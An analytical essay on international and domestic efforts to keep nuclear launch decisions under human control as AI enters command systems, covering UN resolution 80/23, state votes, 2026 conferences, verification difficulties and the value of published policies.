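
A public promise can bind a state without a treaty. In 1974 the International Court of Justice ruled that France had taken on a legal duty by announcing that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Such a promise is binding only if the government intended to be bound. Most statements on human control describe a policy that the government says it already has, so its lawyers could easily deny that it intended to bind itself.

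Section 1638 has a firmer legal basis because Congress passed it. It says that the use of AI "should not compromise" the principle that people must act to carry out the president's decisions. That would count against a computer that sent a launch order straight to the missiles. It does not affect software that assesses warnings or ranks strikes, and that sentence contains no penalty and no limit on spending. In 2023 Senator Edward Markey and several members of the House proposed a stronger rule, a ban on spending federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that lacked meaningful human control. Auditors could have looked for violations of that ban, because someone has to approve the spending, but Congress did not pass the bill.

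### What the General Assembly demanded

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on the subject, proposed by Mexico. In resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2025), the Assembly demanded that states maintain "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems until they have eliminated nuclear weapons. It urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put this into practice and rule out systems that start a decision on nuclear use by themselves. It also asked states to work on common understandings and confidence-building measures, and put the subject on its agenda for 2026.

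The Assembly can only recommend, even when it uses the word "demands". As written, though, the demand is broader than the national pledges, because it covers entire systems and not just a decision or the actions a government considers critical. It is also vague, since "oversight" might mean a person on the loop, who can stop a system but does not have to approve what it does. Switzerland voted in favour but complained that the text did not address what human control requires for nuclear weapons specifically.

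The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) records 118 votes for the resolution, 9 against and 44 abstentions. France, the United Kingdom, the United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea were among the nine that voted against it. China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*. No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution, although seven say they support the principle behind it.

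Mexico had tried to avoid this result. It began consultations in July and accepted changes to the draft. The text takes note of the Biden-Xi statement and of the British and French promise on informing and executing decisions to use nuclear weapons, but it leaves out the United States as a party to that promise. *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (UN Transcripts, 2025) records that Egypt, which voted in favour, regretted that the draft had lost much of its ambition and that the nuclear powers still had not supported it.

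### Why states that accept the principle voted against it

France explained the vote on behalf of the three Western nuclear powers. Its *Explanation of vote* (2025) gives the reason in one sentence, stating that the resolution does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. The next sentence repeats the three countries' own pledge on human control in informing and executing decisions to use nuclear weapons.

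The complaint about balance has some substance. The only benefits of AI that the resolution mentions are for disarmament, such as better verification, and it does not say that AI might make early warning more reliable. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. India also abstained, arguing that AI might improve nuclear command and that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology. Switzerland thought the text confused ordinary computer faults with weaknesses specific to AI, which is a fair criticism, since the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 did not involve AI. Australia shared the complaint about balance but voted in favour because it thought the resolution sent a useful signal about human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. It also encouraged Mexico to keep talking to the nuclear powers.

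The missing benefits therefore seem a weak reason for the three countries to vote against a principle they hold, and they probably had others. The resolution opens by calling total elimination the only absolute guarantee against nuclear weapons, and most of the joint statement consists of objections to other disarmament proposals. The resolution would also have the nuclear powers explain to other states how they put their policies into practice, which the joint paper of 2022 does not commit them to do.

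The United States had a further objection, at least to a companion resolution on military AI in general. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes its delegation's warning against "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". That objection cannot explain the French and British votes on the nuclear text, because neither country opposed the companion resolution or abstained on it.

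Russia's delegate said that AI in nuclear command was inseparable from the wider strategic balance, and that nuclear-armed states should be the main ones to discuss it. He called the resolution premature because states had not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" meant, which he said would make any commitment speculative and open to many interpretations.

He was right about the definitions, and Russia had already objected to "meaningful human control" on similar grounds. But the resolution asked states to develop common understandings, which might lead to definitions. A few months later, Russia told the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference that human involvement and judgement play a decisive role in its nuclear forces, without defining either term. The two positions are consistent only if Russia objects to other states judging whether it keeps its word.

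Russia has a stronger case for its view that the nuclear powers should talk among themselves. They know how their systems work, and only they have anything to trade. But they have hardly begun. The Future of Life Institute reported in February 2025 that an official dialogue on nuclear risks among the five permanent members of the Security Council did not cover AI. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association knew of no active discussions among the major nuclear-armed states on how to apply or enforce the principle of human control.

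Some supporters of the resolution shared the abolitionists' worry that it might make nuclear weapons look acceptable. Zimbabwe voted for it but said that its vote was not "a license for any use or threat of use of nuclear weapons".

### The conferences of 2026

The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows five states to have nuclear weapons while they pursue disarmament, review it about every five years. Their latest conference ended in May 2026 without a consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). It was the third consecutive failure, after 2015 and 2022. An agreed final document could have turned the separate American, French and Russian reports on human control into a common commitment. Without one, each government can still revise its own statement at any time.

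The United States and China held a first round of official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, six months before the Biden-Xi statement. In September 2026, after President Trump met Xi, the two governments agreed on a new dialogue about advanced AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Axios reported. Such a channel could be valuable in a crisis if, for example, one country's software had probed the other's networks without orders. But the announced subject was AI in general, and the two governments still have no agreed interpretation of the Biden-Xi sentence.

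AI in nuclear command was due to be on the agenda when the General Assembly's committee on disarmament met again in October 2026, though an agenda item does not require a vote. India repeated its position in the debate. News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) quotes its delegate, Manish Tewari, as saying that the decision to use nuclear weapons "should be taken by humans". India had told the same committee a year earlier that such decisions *would* be taken by humans, and in February 2026 it told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that they *will* remain under human control. The change in wording may mean nothing, but it shows how little such statements commit a government to when there is no agreed text. In the same month, the UN announced an initiative on the military uses of AI, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative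 will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026).

The most demanding call came from states without nuclear weapons. On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons ended their first review conference with a declaration calling on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. According to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, the declaration warned about AI in early warning systems and in command, control and communications. It therefore addressed the informing stage explicitly, unlike the Biden-Xi and Indian statements. The parties also said states must immediately stop relying on nuclear weapons for their security, so they asked for human control without accepting that it makes the weapons legitimate.

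All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, so the declaration has no direct effect on the systems it describes. However, another 46 countries attended as observers and may adopt its wording elsewhere.

### Why a promise about software is hard to inspect

Nuclear arms control has traditionally dealt with objects that inspectors can count. Under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could choose a missile at a base and count the warheads on it, which the host covered to hide their design. Between visits, satellites could watch silos, submarines and bomber bases. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor. *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (UA.News, 2026) reports that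 strategic arsenals have no binding limits for the first time since 1972.

A promise to keep people in control is hard to verify because it concerns who does what, and in what order. Suppose a government shows foreign inspectors a command-post console on which an officer has to turn a key before a launch order can go out. The inspectors can confirm that the key exists and that the order stops without it, but they cannot rule out that a computer in another building can send the same order by another route. A hidden program needs none of the fuel, crews, transport or test flights that might give away a hidden missile, and an engineer can install it in minutes after the inspectors leave.

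Cryptography offers a partial solution. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a completely different hash. A government could give inspectors the hash of its launch software, and they could later check, without reading the program, that the installed copy produces the same hash.

The method has serious limits, however. A matching hash shows that nobody has changed the program, but not what the program does. Inspectors would also have to trust the host's computer to calculate the hash correctly. The software needs regular security updates, and each one would change the hash and start a new argument about what else had changed. A machine-learning model is even harder to verify, because its developers may be unable to predict how it will respond to data from a real attack.

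Physicists face a similar problem with warheads, whose designs are secret. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston described a way to confirm that a warhead is genuine without learning anything about its design. The host prepares the detectors so that every genuine warhead produces the same reading, which reveals nothing about the design, while a fake produces a different one. This works because a warhead has a fixed physical composition that inspectors can compare with a reference warhead. They have nothing comparable to measure when checking whether a president will really be free to refuse.

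Inspectors could learn more by watching people carry out an exercise. They could see whether officers receive separate reports from each sensor, and whether the president's list of options includes waiting. But the host would choose which exercise to show, and officers might follow a different procedure in a war. The exercise would also reveal how the host's leaders expect to act under attack, which could help an enemy plan an attack.

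Governments have shown little interest even in the easier kind of verification. In 2025 Brazil and Norway proposed a UN group of scientific and technical experts on verifying nuclear disarmament. France and India supported it. The United States voted against it, citing the cost, and Russia said it would not take part or give any weight to the group's findings.

Without inspections, outsiders depend on spies and on insiders who talk. Bruce Blair publicly described Perimeter in 1993, about eight years after it entered service. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed and former officers had become willing to discuss the system.

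An agreement would also need to define what it forbids. If Herbert Lin is right that even a word processor can count as AI, nearly every office in nuclear command would violate a ban on all AI. A ban on "dangerous" uses would leave each government to decide which of its own uses were dangerous. Lin's example of AI-directed attacks on satellites suggests that both sides could comply fully with a nuclear agreement and still end up in the war it was meant to prevent. These are good reasons to doubt that a general treaty on AI and nuclear weapons would work. They count less against a narrow rule, such as a ban on any system that can launch without a human act, because governments would know what they had agreed to.

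### Would anyone want to cheat?

The lack of inspection matters more when a government has more to gain by breaking its promise. The gain from letting a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons is different from the gain from letting it inform a human's decision.

Most governments' promises to leave the final launch decision to humans are fairly believable even without inspection, because these governments have a strong interest in keeping them. A state that secretly allowed a machine to launch nuclear weapons would risk an accidental war and gain little deterrence, since a system cannot deter an enemy that does not know about it. Leaders who expect to die in a first strike may still be tempted, because they may want retaliation to follow whether or not the enemy knows about the system. The Soviet leaders who kept Perimeter secret probably reasoned this way.

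By contrast, software that informs the decision may give a government an advantage, for example by recognising a launch sooner or predicting where an enemy's submarines will be. The advantage lasts longer if nobody knows about the software, so a government that feared falling behind would have strong reason to adopt it quietly and to decide that none of it was critical. The Biden-Xi statement is easier to believe partly because it commits the two governments to little. The wider pledges would do more to protect a leader's judgement, but outsiders have more reason to doubt them.

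### What an unverified promise can still do

Governments have made useful promises about nuclear weapons that nobody could fully check. In 1991 Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev separately announced that they would withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons. Both sides withdrew most of these weapons without a treaty or inspections. The United States later accused Russia of not fully keeping its promise, and the two countries had no agreed way to settle the dispute.

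In January 1994 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming missiles at each other's countries. Their agreement resembles a promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, because a missile's target is a setting in a computer. Neither government could verify what the other had done, and crews could restore the old targets within minutes. The agreement therefore did almost nothing to restrain a deliberate attack. But American crews set their Minuteman missiles to targets in the open ocean, so a missile launched by accident would probably have fallen into the sea. The United States got that benefit whether or not Russia kept its side of the agreement.

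A promise of human control can work in the same way, as long as it changes what the armed forces do. This is the best argument for publishing policies, as the General Assembly asked states to do. An officer or contractor told to remove a human check could point to the policy and ask who had changed it. Publication also makes a policy harder to abandon. If Russia announced tomorrow that machines would retaliate automatically, other governments could quote its 2026 report in response and reasonably suspect a bluff.

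But a single sentence will have little effect inside a bureaucracy. A policy that listed the functions the government considers critical, and specified what a person must be able to see and refuse at each, would give officers something to apply. Governments could publish such a policy without revealing any code and still keep most details secret, although an enemy might learn something about where to direct its deception.

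Governments could begin their discussions by agreeing on terms. In 2021 a US national commission on AI recommended that the main nuclear powers affirm human control and that Washington discuss AI's effect on crises with Moscow and Beijing. Most of the affirmations have been made, but the discussions lag far behind. There is a precedent for defining "human control" and "in the loop" together, since the five permanent members of the UN Security Council agreed on a glossary of nuclear terms in 2015, under Chinese leadership. Shared definitions would also address one of Russia's main stated reasons for voting against the resolution, which was that it lacked them. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) attributes the resolution's limits to great-power rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons. Governments could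 agree on a glossary despite these problems, though it would not remove them.

Domestic law is the most promising route to verification, because secrecy is less of an obstacle for a country's own auditors than for foreign inspectors. Congressional staff and government auditors with security clearances already examine American nuclear command systems. Congress could extend section 1638 to the informing stage and require an annual report, with a classified annex, on where AI is used in warning and planning. Auditors could then check whether the screens in a warning centre still show each sensor's data separately, which a foreign inspector is unlikely to see.

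A reporting requirement would not by itself prevent the United States from putting useful software into service. If a law did that, critics could reasonably object that it restricted the United States while leaving its rivals free. Americans could use the reports to check whether their government was keeping its promise, but would learn nothing from them about Russia or China, where no independent legislature could demand such a report.
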